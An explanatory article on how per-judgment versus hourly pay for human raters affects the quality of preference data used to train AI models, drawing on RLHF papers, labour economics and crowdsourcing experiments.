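# How paying raters per judgment changes the quality of AI preference data

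## How is AI preference data made, and how are its raters paid?

Companies that build AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human opinion. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The company collects many of these picks and trains the model to write the kind of answer that people tend to pick. Researchers call the records of these picks preference data. One comparison by one person is a judgment, the person who makes it is a rater, and whoever pays for it (a laboratory, a data company, an academic) is the buyer.

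Many raters earn a fixed sum for each comparison, however long it takes. Economists call this per-judgment pay a piece rate. Other raters earn an hourly wage, and some earn nothing. How raters are paid matters because judging carefully takes effort, while a random click on A takes almost none and looks the same in the data as a considered choice of A over B. Few experiments have varied pay for preference data, so much of the evidence about pay comes from other kinds of online work.

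### From one judgment to a trained model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) includes the instructions that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave its raters. In one example from the instructions, a cat owner who has just got a dog asks an AI model how to introduce the two animals. One answer suggests going slowly, giving each animal a place to retreat to, and calling a professional if there is serious trouble. A second answer claims that 70% of homes with several pets have this problem, and that feeding the animals side by side at every meal always works. The second answer sounds better informed, but the statistic is made up and the advice is wrong.

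Anthropic's raters chatted with a model about more or less anything. At each turn they saw two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. They could also mark how strong their preference was, but Anthropic discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Each remaining comparison therefore records only which answer the rater preferred, whether the rater spent ten seconds or ten minutes on it.

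For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The pairs train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. If answer A scores Δ points more than answer B, then

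P(a rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Say the cautious answer about the dog, A, scores 1.5 and the confident one, B, scores 0.5. Then Δ is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or 73%, that the rater picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. If the rater picked A, the penalty is 0.31 and the gap between the scores widens a little. If the rater picked B, the penalty is 1.31 and training pushes the gap the other way, 2.7 times as strongly. The calculation is the same whether the rater picked B after some thought or because it was easier to click.

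In the last step, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same formula without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their probabilities under the starting model. With either method, a laboratory can probably do little about bad judgments once the data has arrived, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out.

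### Ways of paying, and who uses them

| Form of pay | What the rater earns | Who uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per judgment | A fixed price for each comparison | Buyers on Mechanical Turk, many academic projects |
| Per hour | A wage for time worked | Several AI laboratories, data companies that hire experts |
| Base pay plus bonus | A guaranteed sum, and more for good or plentiful work | Academic projects, some data companies |
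| Credits | Units to spend on a platform or convert into money | Platforms that pay the public to vote |
| Bounty | A posted sum for a particular result, such as exposing a fault | AI companies and public feedback platforms |
| Tip | A sum somebody chooses to give after seeing the feedback | Public feedback platforms |
| No pay | Nothing beyond use of the service | Public voting sites, chatbots that ask their own users |

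Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, is an online marketplace for small tasks. The buyer posts a batch at a price per task, workers choose which tasks to do, and the buyer approves or rejects the results. Prolific is a similar marketplace aimed at researchers, where the buyer also sets a price per submission but bases it on how long the task should take. In a typical case, *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), a project on socially skilled language models, paid American raters $1.50 per task and expected each task to take no more than ten minutes, which comes to at least $9 an hour. A rater who finished in five minutes would have made $18 an hour, and one who needed fifteen would have made $6. Some buyers also set a minimum time. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) paid Prolific raters the equivalent of $11 an hour and required them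 to spend at least 30 seconds on every item.

AI laboratories mostly get preference data through data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which find, screen and manage the raters and deliver the results. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small contract as one worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The laboratory pays the data company and the data company pays the raters, and the two payments need not take the same form. A laboratory that pays per judgment may be buying the work of raters paid by the hour, or the reverse.

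A lot of preference data comes from unpaid users. ChatGPT has shown its users two answers and asked which they prefer, the image generator Midjourney records which of several pictures a user selects, and visitors to the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between models. Lambert notes that some companies train on such votes and others only use them to compare models.

### What developers have disclosed about pay

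The published information on rater pay is incomplete and mostly old, but it shows that OpenAI was paying by the hour early on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) paid raters an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they completed. For *WebGPT* (2021), a model that answered questions with the help of a web browser, OpenAI hired contractors through Surge AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork and again paid them by the hour. It also asked them whether they had found any shortcuts for working faster. InstructGPT relied on about 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI, and 17 of the 19 who answered a survey agreed that their pay was fair.

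Anthropic paid some raters per task and others by the hour. Its regular team had around 30 raters. Roughly half came from Mechanical Turk and were paid per task, at a price Anthropic raised when tasks ran slow. The other half came from Upwork, where hourly pay is easy to arrange. The Mechanical Turk raters produced 80 to 85% of the comparisons in a typical week, which Bai and colleagues attribute to those raters opting in to more work and to a pay structure that encouraged quicker conversations. They also found it easier to get very high-quality conversations from people on hourly pay, but this was an impression from collecting preference data, not the result of an experiment. The two groups came from different marketplaces and worked different amounts, and Bai and colleagues do not report how accurate each group was.

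Pay figures appear mostly in academic work. For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $2.50 for a batch of 30 comparisons, or about 8 cents a judgment. At that rate, a worker must finish a comparison every 41 seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface* (2021), a study of ordinary data labeling, combined base pay with a bonus. Participants earned $4.25 for a half-hour session plus 2 cents for each correct label. A buyer can pay such a bonus only if they know which labels are correct, and often nobody knows that for preferences.

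Developers of large preference datasets tend to disclose less about pay. In the ethics statement for *HelpSteer* (2023), Nvidia writes that Scale AI sets "fair and competitive pay" based on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, but gives no figure. Nvidia used much the same wording for *HelpSteer2* (2024) and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta published detailed statistics on the volume and length of over a million comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches, but not on wages. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset from Peking University, is an exception. It reports that 30 full-time raters in Beijing earned an estimated $8.56 to $10.23 an hour, against a local minimum wage of $3.66.

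Papers often don't report how annotators were compensated. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks, only some of which involved preferences, from papers at the main language-technology conferences. Papers from 2018 to 2021 left out compensation for 62.5% of tasks, and papers from 2022 to 2025 for 36.7%. The later papers gave a specific rate for only 31.8% of tasks. Reporting is probably less common than these figures suggest, because the search favoured papers that emphasise their human annotation and could not include laboratories that publish nothing about their data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

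### The market in late 2026

The most visible change is the shift from crowdsourcing toward expert annotators. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% of annotation tasks in 2018–2021 to 25.0% in 2022–2025, while tasks for highly expert annotators rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Bianet's October 2026 news report *Humans in the machine* describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers that send programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists to AI companies, at rates that can reach $150 an hour or more.

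*The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For roles open to US residents, the median advertised rate in mathematics and science was $90 an hour. Rates differed widely between companies. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Surge AI paid at least $20 an hour for active work in 2022, but that was the minimum for people without special expertise, so it isn't directly comparable with the $300 median.

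These advertisements show what companies offer, not what raters actually earn, and they cover all kinds of AI training work, not just comparing answers. A list of hourly rates also doesn't show how much work is still paid per item.

The clearest source for the claim that laboratories now prefer hourly pay is Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, an undated guide for customers. It recommends hourly pay, at least at the start, and says that many of the top laboratories Mercor works with have adopted it. The guide warns that raters paid per task rush, skip hard items in favour of easy ones, and need a new price every time the instructions change. It concedes that hourly raters have little reason to work quickly, and suggests monitoring their time. All of this is plausible, but Mercor's fee is a fixed percentage of what raters earn, so it makes more money when their hourly rates are higher.

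Some research projects still pay per item, though the example here involves exam questions rather than preferences. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a collection of multilingual exam questions from November, offered contributors either co-authorship or $0.50 to $0.70 per question-and-answer pair, with higher rates for larger deliveries. There is good evidence of a move towards experts, but weaker evidence of a move towards hourly pay. Nobody has published the share of preference judgments that laboratories buy at a fixed price each.

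### Four measures of quality

A buyer cannot see care, only clicks, and so has to use some stand-in for it.

The most common check is agreement between raters, which the buyer measures by having two people judge the same pair and counting how often they match. Two people choosing at random would match half the time. InstructGPT's raters matched 73% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired without the screening test it had given the first, matched 77% of the time, which suggests that agreement and rater quality are different things. In the summarization project, the researchers who had written the instructions agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

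Honest raters can disagree, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the expected rate. Suppose 73% of careful people prefer answer A. Two of them chosen at random both pick A with probability 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.533, and both pick B with probability 0.27 × 0.27, or 0.073, so they agree about 61% of the time and disagree 39% of the time. The rate also depends on the material. As Llama 2 improved, the share of pairs that raters marked as nearly equal rose dramatically, because both answers were good. At Anthropic, raters who chose difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so paying for agreement would have rewarded raters for choosing easy topics.

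Still, differences in taste don't explain all disagreement. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed their comparisons with each other, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that rise may have been politeness, but much of it presumably came from one person pointing out what the other had missed. High agreement doesn't prove that raters were careful either, because two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly without reading the answers.

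Buyers also check raters' accuracy with gold questions, which are hidden test items whose right answer is already settled. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how Scale AI built a stock of benchmark items from cases where several trusted raters agreed. They threw away the data of raters who did badly on quality-control questions. But items on which trusted raters agree are mostly easy, so a rater can pass them all while guessing on the close calls. When raters hold their own conversations, as at Anthropic, no answers are settled in advance, and Bai and colleagues could not easily make the method work.

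A buyer can also test whether raters are consistent with themselves by showing them the same pair some days later with the order reversed. Someone who clicks at random will contradict the earlier choice half the time. Unlike comparing raters with each other, this test doesn't penalize a rater with unusual but stable tastes. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer will also pass. Stiennon and colleagues ran a looser check on their raters as a group. In most batches, they included comparisons between summaries from the same early model and summaries written by people, and tracked how often raters preferred one source to the other. That rate stayed roughly constant, so the group's standards had not drifted, but a stable average can't show whether any one rater was consistent.

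Finally, the buyer can train a model on the data and test how good the model is. This measure matters most, but it is the slowest and most expensive. The result also depends on everything else that went into the model, and it can contradict the other measures. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time, yet Anthropic trained useful models on the raters' judgments. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the raters with the poorest agreement, the reward model did not improve.

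Testing a reward model on more judgments from the same raters can also miss mistakes that those raters share. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72% of choices by raters who had supplied training data and 70% of choices by raters who had not. This suggests that the models had not mainly learned individual raters' quirks, but they could still have learned mistakes that most raters make. Anthropic's raters, for example, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learned to favour dead links would have scored well when tested on those raters' choices.

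## Why would a fixed price per judgment make raters less careful?

In an invented example, a buyer pays $0.30 for each judgment. A rater who reads both answers properly and checks a claim or two takes four minutes per judgment and earns $4.50 an hour. A rater who glances at the answers for 30 seconds earns $36 an hour. In four minutes, the careful rater earns $0.30 and the quick one earns $2.40, so reading properly costs a rater $2.10 a pair in lost income.

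A higher price doesn't remove the incentive to rush. At $1.20 a judgment, the careful rater earns a decent $18 an hour, but the quick one earns $144. The quick rater still earns eight times as much, and the gap in dollars has grown.

On an hourly wage of $18, both raters earn $18 an hour, so they lose no pay by reading properly or by dawdling. The buyer pays $1.20 for a judgment that takes four minutes and $6 for one that takes 20 because the rater was also watching television. *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)* (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000), a business-school case study of a windshield company, opens with a similar complaint, that installers were on the clock for eight hours but spent only two and a half fitting windshields, which take about an hour each. A buyer can cap the paid time per task, but Mercor concedes that a cap puts raters off complex tasks, a fault it also finds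 with per-judgment pay.

Still, slowness is the easier fault to manage, because the buyer can see it on the bill.

### A rater who sometimes tosses a coin

*How Humans Help LLMs* reduces a rater's care to one number, the effort rate η (eta), which runs from 0 to 1. On each pair the rater judges with care with probability η, and otherwise tosses a coin. Let p be the share of careful people who prefer the more popular of the two answers. A careful judgment lands on that answer with probability p and a coin toss with probability 1/2, so

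P(the rater picks the more popular answer) = ηp + (1 − η)/2 = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

| Effort rate η | Clear pair (p = 0.90) | Middling pair (p = 0.75) | Close call (p = 0.55) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 75% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 70% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A rater who guesses at random half the time does noticeably worse than a careful one on clear pairs, but only two and a half percentage points worse on close calls, a gap that a buyer would struggle to notice. Close calls become more common as models improve, as Meta found with Llama 2.

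The rater chooses η by weighing pay against effort, which grows with η. In the model, the rater makes a set number of judgments, so a fixed price per judgment gives the same pay at every η. The rater therefore does best by minimizing effort, which means setting η = 0 and tossing a coin for every judgment. The model understates the incentive to be careless because it holds the number of judgments constant, whereas a real rater who stops reading can also make more judgments and earn more.

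Real raters are more careful than the model predicts. Anthropic got most of its comparisons from people on per-task pay, yet its raters agreed with its researchers more often than they would have by choosing at random. Some people like to do a job properly, some find random clicking dull, and some worry about losing the work. The model includes none of these motives until the buyer starts to pay for measured effort, which a later section covers.

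It also leaves out shortcuts, which is probably its most serious omission. A rater in a hurry rarely picks at random. Picking the longer answer, or the one with more headings, is just as quick and feels more like work. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, a rater who always picks it will be right 60% of the time without reading either answer, the same as a rater with an effort rate of 0.4 on the middling pairs in the table. Random picks cancel out over many judgments because they favour long and short answers equally, but a reward model can learn the shortcut's consistent bias towards long answers as if it were a human preference.

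There is some evidence that the noise in human feedback leans in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Random answers would shrink a majority but wouldn't systematically reverse it, although chance alone will flip some close verdicts. These raters scored harm on a scale rather than choosing between two answers, and the cause of their inconsistency need not be laziness. Ghafouri and colleagues cite decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no real opinion.

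Effort is hard to infer from the data because low accuracy and inconsistency can come from either carelessness or hard questions. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that an AI model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. About 67% of the lawyers' judgments matched the intended order. If every careful lawyer would have chosen the document that was meant to be better, the formula gives an effort rate of only 0.34. If the lawyers were careful every time, then p was 0.67 and the documents were hard to tell apart. The 67% fits both readings, but the second is more plausible because these were experienced attorneys, and many of them donated their time and so had no money to gain by rushing.

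People also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Random choices would match 50% of the time on average, and fixed preferences close to 100%. The model assumes that careful raters contradict themselves only occasionally.

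### Paying for what the buyer can count

Economists call it moral hazard when one person chooses how much care to take and someone else, who cannot see that choice, bears the consequences. The standard example is a driver with full insurance who stops locking the car. Here the rater chooses the level of care, η, and the buyer gets worse data if the rater is careless.

A buyer can have an expert redo some of a rater's judgments and see how often the two agree, but a reliable check can take a lot of the expert's time. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many judgments such a check needs to reliably separate good raters from poor ones. On three of four real preference datasets, it needed 100 to 500 per rater, even with a checker who already knows what share of people prefer each answer. If a rater makes 1,000 judgments a week, the expert must redo a few hundred of them every week, and the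 buyer might as well hire the expert to do the rating. On the fourth dataset, where most of the preferences were clear, far fewer checks were enough.

The buyer can count judgments cheaply, but measuring care is expensive. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed jobs like this. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, paying for one part of a job both makes people work harder and shifts their attention towards that part.

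Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, set out a simple version of the mathematics. A worker chooses a speed s and a level of care c, and earns γ + αs, where γ is a fixed sum and α is the price per unit of output. Speed and care have a personal cost C(s, c), and going faster makes it harder to be careful. The worker speeds up until a little more speed costs as much as it pays, which is α. Care pays nothing, so the worker takes only as much as comes naturally, up to the point where more would be a burden. If the price rises and the worker speeds up by a small amount ds, care changes by

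dc = −(C_sc / C_cc) ds

C_sc is how much more tiring extra care becomes as the worker speeds up, and C_cc is how much more tiring it becomes as the worker takes more care. Both are positive, so care falls as speed rises.

On an hourly wage α is zero, and the worker settles at a natural pace and a natural level of care. Hong and colleagues assume this level of care is above zero because people have some regard for their employer and get bored doing nothing. The argument for hourly pay depends on this assumption, because if care were purely a burden, as in the coin-toss model, a rater paid by the hour would also toss coins, but more slowly.

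Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a flat wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output perfectly well. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be on the other parts that compete with it for attention. Preference rating fits this description closely, because judgments are easy to count but careful reading is hard to measure. They also suggest ways around the problem, but these don't suit rating very well. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another, but a buyer can't split a judgment this way, because the person who chooses between the responses has to have read them. Or the employer can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them, for example by setting a minimum time per item. That stops the fastest clicking, but a rater can still wait out the minimum time without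 reading.

Hong and colleagues tested the theory in five factories in Fujian, China, which made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The factories' usual inspections were light and did not identify who had made a faulty item. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded its maker, so the workers had no reason to think anyone could trace bad work to them. The researchers then offered the workers a bonus for output, worth about 40% of base pay. Across 126 workers, output rose by 25.6% and the defect rate by 61.3%.

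Almost all of this came from workers whose base pay was a flat wage. Their output rose by 50.1% and their defect rate by 97.2%. Among workers whose base pay was already a piece rate, output rose by 4.9% and defects did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. If the same holds for raters, most of the harm comes from switching to a price per judgment, and raising that price later may do little further damage. But making clocks is very different from comparing answers, and the experiments on crowd workers described next are better evidence.

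### Who ends up doing the work

A fixed price per judgment also affects whose judgments end up in the data, even if no rater changes their behaviour or quits. If the two raters from the opening example each work for an hour, the careful one contributes 15 judgments and the quick one 120, so 89% of the data comes from the quick rater. Similarly, the half of Anthropic's team on per-task pay produced most of the comparisons, though nobody has shown that they were less careful than the others.

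The careful rater on $4.50 an hour will look for something better and quit, while the quick rater on $36 will stay. Giberson (2011), on the blog Knowledge Problem, summarises an argument by the computer scientist Panos Ipeirotis that Mechanical Turk was a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad. As an invented example, suppose a careful judgment is worth $0.50 to the buyer and a careless one $0.10, and half of the raters are careful. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay up to the average, $0.30. If careful raters won't work for less than $0.40, they leave. The average judgment is then worth $0.10, so that becomes the price. Ipeirotis blamed the lack of a good reputation system for workers. Data companies that interview and test their raters can reduce the problem, at least if careful people do better on the tests.

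Paying more per judgment might not bring careful raters back. In *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, Guiteras and Jack asked casual workers in rural Malawi for the lowest piece rate they would accept, then chose the rate to offer at random. This let them separate the effect of higher pay on effort from its effect on who took the job. A higher rate got people to produce more, but it did not attract more productive workers, and the men it attracted were less productive on average. The study compares high and low piece rates, not piece rates and wages, and local labour markets differ a great deal, but it suggests that a buyer shouldn't count on a higher price to attract better raters.

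### Why it worked at Safelite

The best-known evidence in favour of piece rates comes from Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car windows in the United States. During 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate, on average $20 for each window. *Performance Pay and Productivity* (Lazear, 1996) used monthly records for about 3,700 installers, most of whom had worked under both systems, and reported a 36% rise in output. The published version gives 44%, mostly because the earlier figure was a gap of 0.36 in natural logarithms, which is a rise of about 43%.

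A little over half of the gain came from the same people working faster. Lazear found that output rose by about 20% when he compared each installer only with himself or herself. Much of the rest came from the most productive installers becoming less likely to leave. Installers who stayed earned 9.6% more on average, and the labour cost of fitting a window fell.

Safelite paid its windshield installers piece rates, but it protected quality by penalizing careless work. Most bad installations showed up quickly because the glass broke, and the company knew who had fitted it. That installer had to replace the windshield in unpaid time, and pay for the glass, before taking on more paid jobs. Safelite also had a system that assigned the unpaid repair to a random installer from the same shop. Everyone knew whose mistake it was, and co-workers soon complained to anyone who kept making them. A fixed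 price per judgment includes no such penalty for careless raters.

The buyer of preference data usually knows which account made each judgment, but bad judgments are hard to identify. No customer complains about them, and an honest rater with unusual tastes might have made the same choice. Without a clear fault, the buyer has no grounds for sending the work back to be redone. Safelite also guaranteed its installers about $11 an hour however few windows they fitted, so a difficult job couldn't push their pay below that. Many raters on per-judgment pay have no such guarantee. Lazear himself thought the case for piece rates was especially strong at Safelite, and wrote that his results did not imply that every firm should adopt them.

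Other studies suggest that the effect of piece rates on quality depends on whether the employer can see bad work. Hong and colleagues list several field experiments in which paying for output did not harm quality, and note that in most of this earlier research the workers knew their employer could observe the quality of their work. Hejazi, Silverman and Perekoppi, in *The High Quality of Piece Rate*, compared technicians at a large home-services company. Technicians on piece rates finished jobs faster than those on hourly wages and had similar defect rates, but their customers were less satisfied. A preference judgment is more like customer satisfaction than a defect, because it is a matter of opinion and hard to check.

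### The threat of losing the work

Buyers have some power over careless raters. On Mechanical Turk they can reject work and refuse to pay for it, and data companies can drop a rater from a project. How well this works depends partly on how much the job is worth to the rater. At $0.30 a judgment, a careful rater who makes 15 judgments an hour earns $4.50 an hour and loses very little by being dropped. At $1.20 a judgment, the same rater earns $18 an hour. If the next best job pays $12 an hour and the project has 20 weeks left at ten hours a week, being dropped would cost the rater $1,200.

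Suppose the rater considers rushing for a week, spending two minutes on each pair instead of four. That would bring in an extra $180, which is worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught that week is below 15%. A higher price per judgment widens the earnings gap between careful and quick raters, but it also gives raters more to lose if they are caught, which is a reason to pay well even when paying per judgment.

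The threat of dismissal is least effective against carelessness that is hard to prove. A buyer who checks a handful of judgments will catch a rater who clicks at random all day, but not one who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the close ones. A buyer who gets stricter will start rejecting honest raters who disagree with the checker, and the others may learn to guess what the checker wants. The threat also has little effect on raters who already plan to leave. Mercor describes raters on per-task pay as doing the minimum that keeps them out of trouble, which is roughly what one would expect from people who fear dismissal and have no other reason to be careful.

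## What happened in experiments that changed how crowd workers were paid?

Crowd workers paid a fixed price per task do rush, but much less than the coin-toss model predicts. Most of the evidence comes from pay experiments on Mechanical Turk between 2009 and 2015. The workers sorted photographs, looked for planets and corrected spelling. None compared answers from AI models, so applying the results to preference data involves some guesswork.

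### Higher prices and quotas

In 2009 two researchers at Yahoo, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, paid people to put shuffled traffic-camera photographs back in order. The camera took the photographs two seconds apart, so their order was hard to tell when traffic was slow. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette, a university magazine, Mason and Watts divided the workers into three pay grades without telling them. The better-paid workers sorted more photographs, but no more accurately.

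The magazine calls the extra money a bonus for accuracy, but *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes it as a fixed reward for each completed task. Yin and colleagues point out that the result is not very surprising if the reward was fixed, because accuracy earned the workers nothing extra.

Mason and Watts suggested a different explanation, called anchoring: workers had no firm idea beforehand of what the job was worth and took the offered price as a guide. In a survey after the task, workers tended to name a fair price somewhat above what they had received, and those paid more named higher prices, so even well-paid workers didn't feel generously paid. Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) also found that higher pay per task did not improve quality.

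Mason and Watts also compared piece rates to quotas, under which a worker is paid only after finishing a bundle of tasks. Quotas produced better work for less money. Some preference projects already pay roughly this way, such as the one that offered $2.50 for a batch of 30 comparisons. But a quota mainly gives people a reason to finish, and a rater can finish 30 comparisons by clicking at random, so quotas may not have the same advantage for preference data.

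Piece-rate theory assumes that workers weigh a task's pay against the time it takes. In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, Horton and Chilton (2010) found that workers responded to the pay but not to how long the task took, and some seemed to aim for a particular sum, such as a multiple of five cents. If raters think like this, they may be less quick to drop hard items for easy ones than Mercor's guide suggests.

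### Raising or cutting pay partway through

If workers judge pay by what they have just been earning, a change in pay should affect them more than the level of pay does. Yin and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 American workers. Each worker did two tasks in a row, and each task paid one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good work. In one version of the experiment, workers had to find five differences between two nearly identical pictures, and in the other they had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes.

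When the bonus stayed the same for both tasks, its size made no measurable difference. Workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4 cents, and in the picture task they spent no more time looking.

Changing the bonus between the two tasks did make a difference. Yin and colleagues measured how much each worker's score changed from the first task to the second, and compared this with workers who had a 4-cent bonus both times. When the bonus rose from 4 to 32 cents, workers spent about a minute and a half longer on the second pair of pictures and gained 0.30 more differences out of five. When it fell from 32 to 4 cents, workers lost 0.62. They had the same 4-cent bonus on the second task as the comparison group, but they had got used to 32 cents on the first.

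Anthropic raised its pay on Mechanical Turk when tasks ran slow. If raters respond like the workers in Yin and colleagues' experiment, a raise may make them more careful for a while, and a later cut may leave them less careful than if pay had never gone up. However, Yin and colleagues varied a bonus for good work, not a fixed price, and observed each worker for only two tasks, so their experiment can't establish how long either effect would last.

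### Planet hunting by the graph, the minute or the mark

The experiment closest to the choice between per-judgment and hourly pay is in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013). The task came from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A star dims slightly when a planet passes in front of it, so workers looked at a graph of a star's brightness over about 35 days and drew a box around anything that looked like a dip. The Planet Hunters team had added artificial dips to some of the graphs, so the researchers knew the right answers, which buyers of preference data usually don't.

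The researchers paid one group a fixed amount per graph, another per minute, and a third per dip marked, regardless of accuracy. To prevent the most blatant abuse, they required workers to spend at least five seconds on each graph, allowed no more than eight marks per graph, and ended the session of anyone who did nothing for three minutes.

For a pilot, the researchers chose prices that would give everyone $4.80 an hour if paid workers behaved like the volunteers. Workers paid per graph were faster than the volunteers and made about $8 an hour. Workers paid per mark made nearly $11, because they marked almost two dips per graph, compared with about 1.4 in the other groups. Some earned over $30 an hour, and workers began comparing pay on online forums.

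Workers may have made the extra marks honestly. Mao and colleagues suspected that someone paid for dips may see more of them when a graph is ambiguous. A rater paid for each fault found in an answer might likewise find more faults.

The researchers then cut both piece rates to bring the groups' earnings closer together and ran the main experiment with 356 new workers. They measured precision, the share of a worker's marks that fell on a planted dip, and recall, the share of the planted dips that the worker found.

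| Pay | Earnings per hour | Time per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 cents a minute | $4.80 | 34.7 seconds | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 3.31 cents a graph | $5.58 | 21.4 seconds | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents a mark | $4.80 | 28.0 seconds | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |
| None (volunteers) | None | About 50 seconds | 1.25 | 65.6% | 51.8% |

Workers paid by the minute spent 62% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph. They found 50% of the dips instead of 45%, and 29% of their marks were wrong instead of 34%. That is a modest gain for so much extra time. At the rates paid, each graph cost about 4.6 cents when workers were paid by the minute and 3.3 cents when they were paid per graph. For the same money, a buyer could have paid per graph and had a second worker mark 40% of the graphs. The experiment doesn't show which would have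 worked better.

The size of the effect on speed is also uncertain. In the pilot, workers paid by the minute spent only about 10% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph. The pilot paid more per graph, and the forum discussions may have affected who took part.

Per-graph pay did the most harm on the hardest graphs, which the averages partly hide. Mao and colleagues measured a graph's difficulty by dividing its random jitter by the depth of the dip. At 0.2, the dip is five times as deep as the typical jitter and fairly easy to see, but at 1 it can disappear into the noise. On the hardest graphs, workers paid per graph found the fewest dips by a wide margin, and their precision fell more with difficulty than any other group's. If raters behave the same way, a buyer who tests them on easy gold questions will underestimate the harm from per-judgment pay.

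Still, the workers paid per graph were far less careless than they could have been. They earned $5.58 an hour, when clicking through the graphs at the five-second minimum would have earned them almost $24. The workers paid by the minute didn't slack off much either. They were inactive for 15% of the time, compared with about 10% in the other groups.

Hourly raters at data companies may be under more pressure than those in the experiments. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) warns that a company on an hourly contract may still run its workforce like a call center, with individual work quotas. A rater who is paid by the hour but must complete 15 judgments an hour has much the same reason to rush as one paid per judgment.

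### Volunteers against paid workers

The volunteers found a slightly larger share of the dips than any paid group and were about as precise as workers paid per graph. They were also the least affected by difficulty. On the easiest graphs, they were less precise than workers paid per graph or per minute, but on the hardest, they were more precise than workers paid per graph or per mark.

The volunteers and paid workers differed in more than pay, so this comparison can't isolate what happens when a buyer stops paying. Planet Hunters attracts many people who visit once, but also committed amateur astronomers, some of whom write their own analysis software. The paid workers had only a short tutorial. The volunteers also used a slightly different interface, and their 50 seconds per graph may include time spent on extra questions that the paid workers never saw.

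The comparison is encouraging for preference data from unpaid people who care about the subject, such as the lawyers who donated their time to *JudgmentBench*. It is less relevant to a chatbot user who is shown two answers and wants to continue the conversation. That user has no pay to lose by clicking quickly, but may also have no interest in judging the answers.

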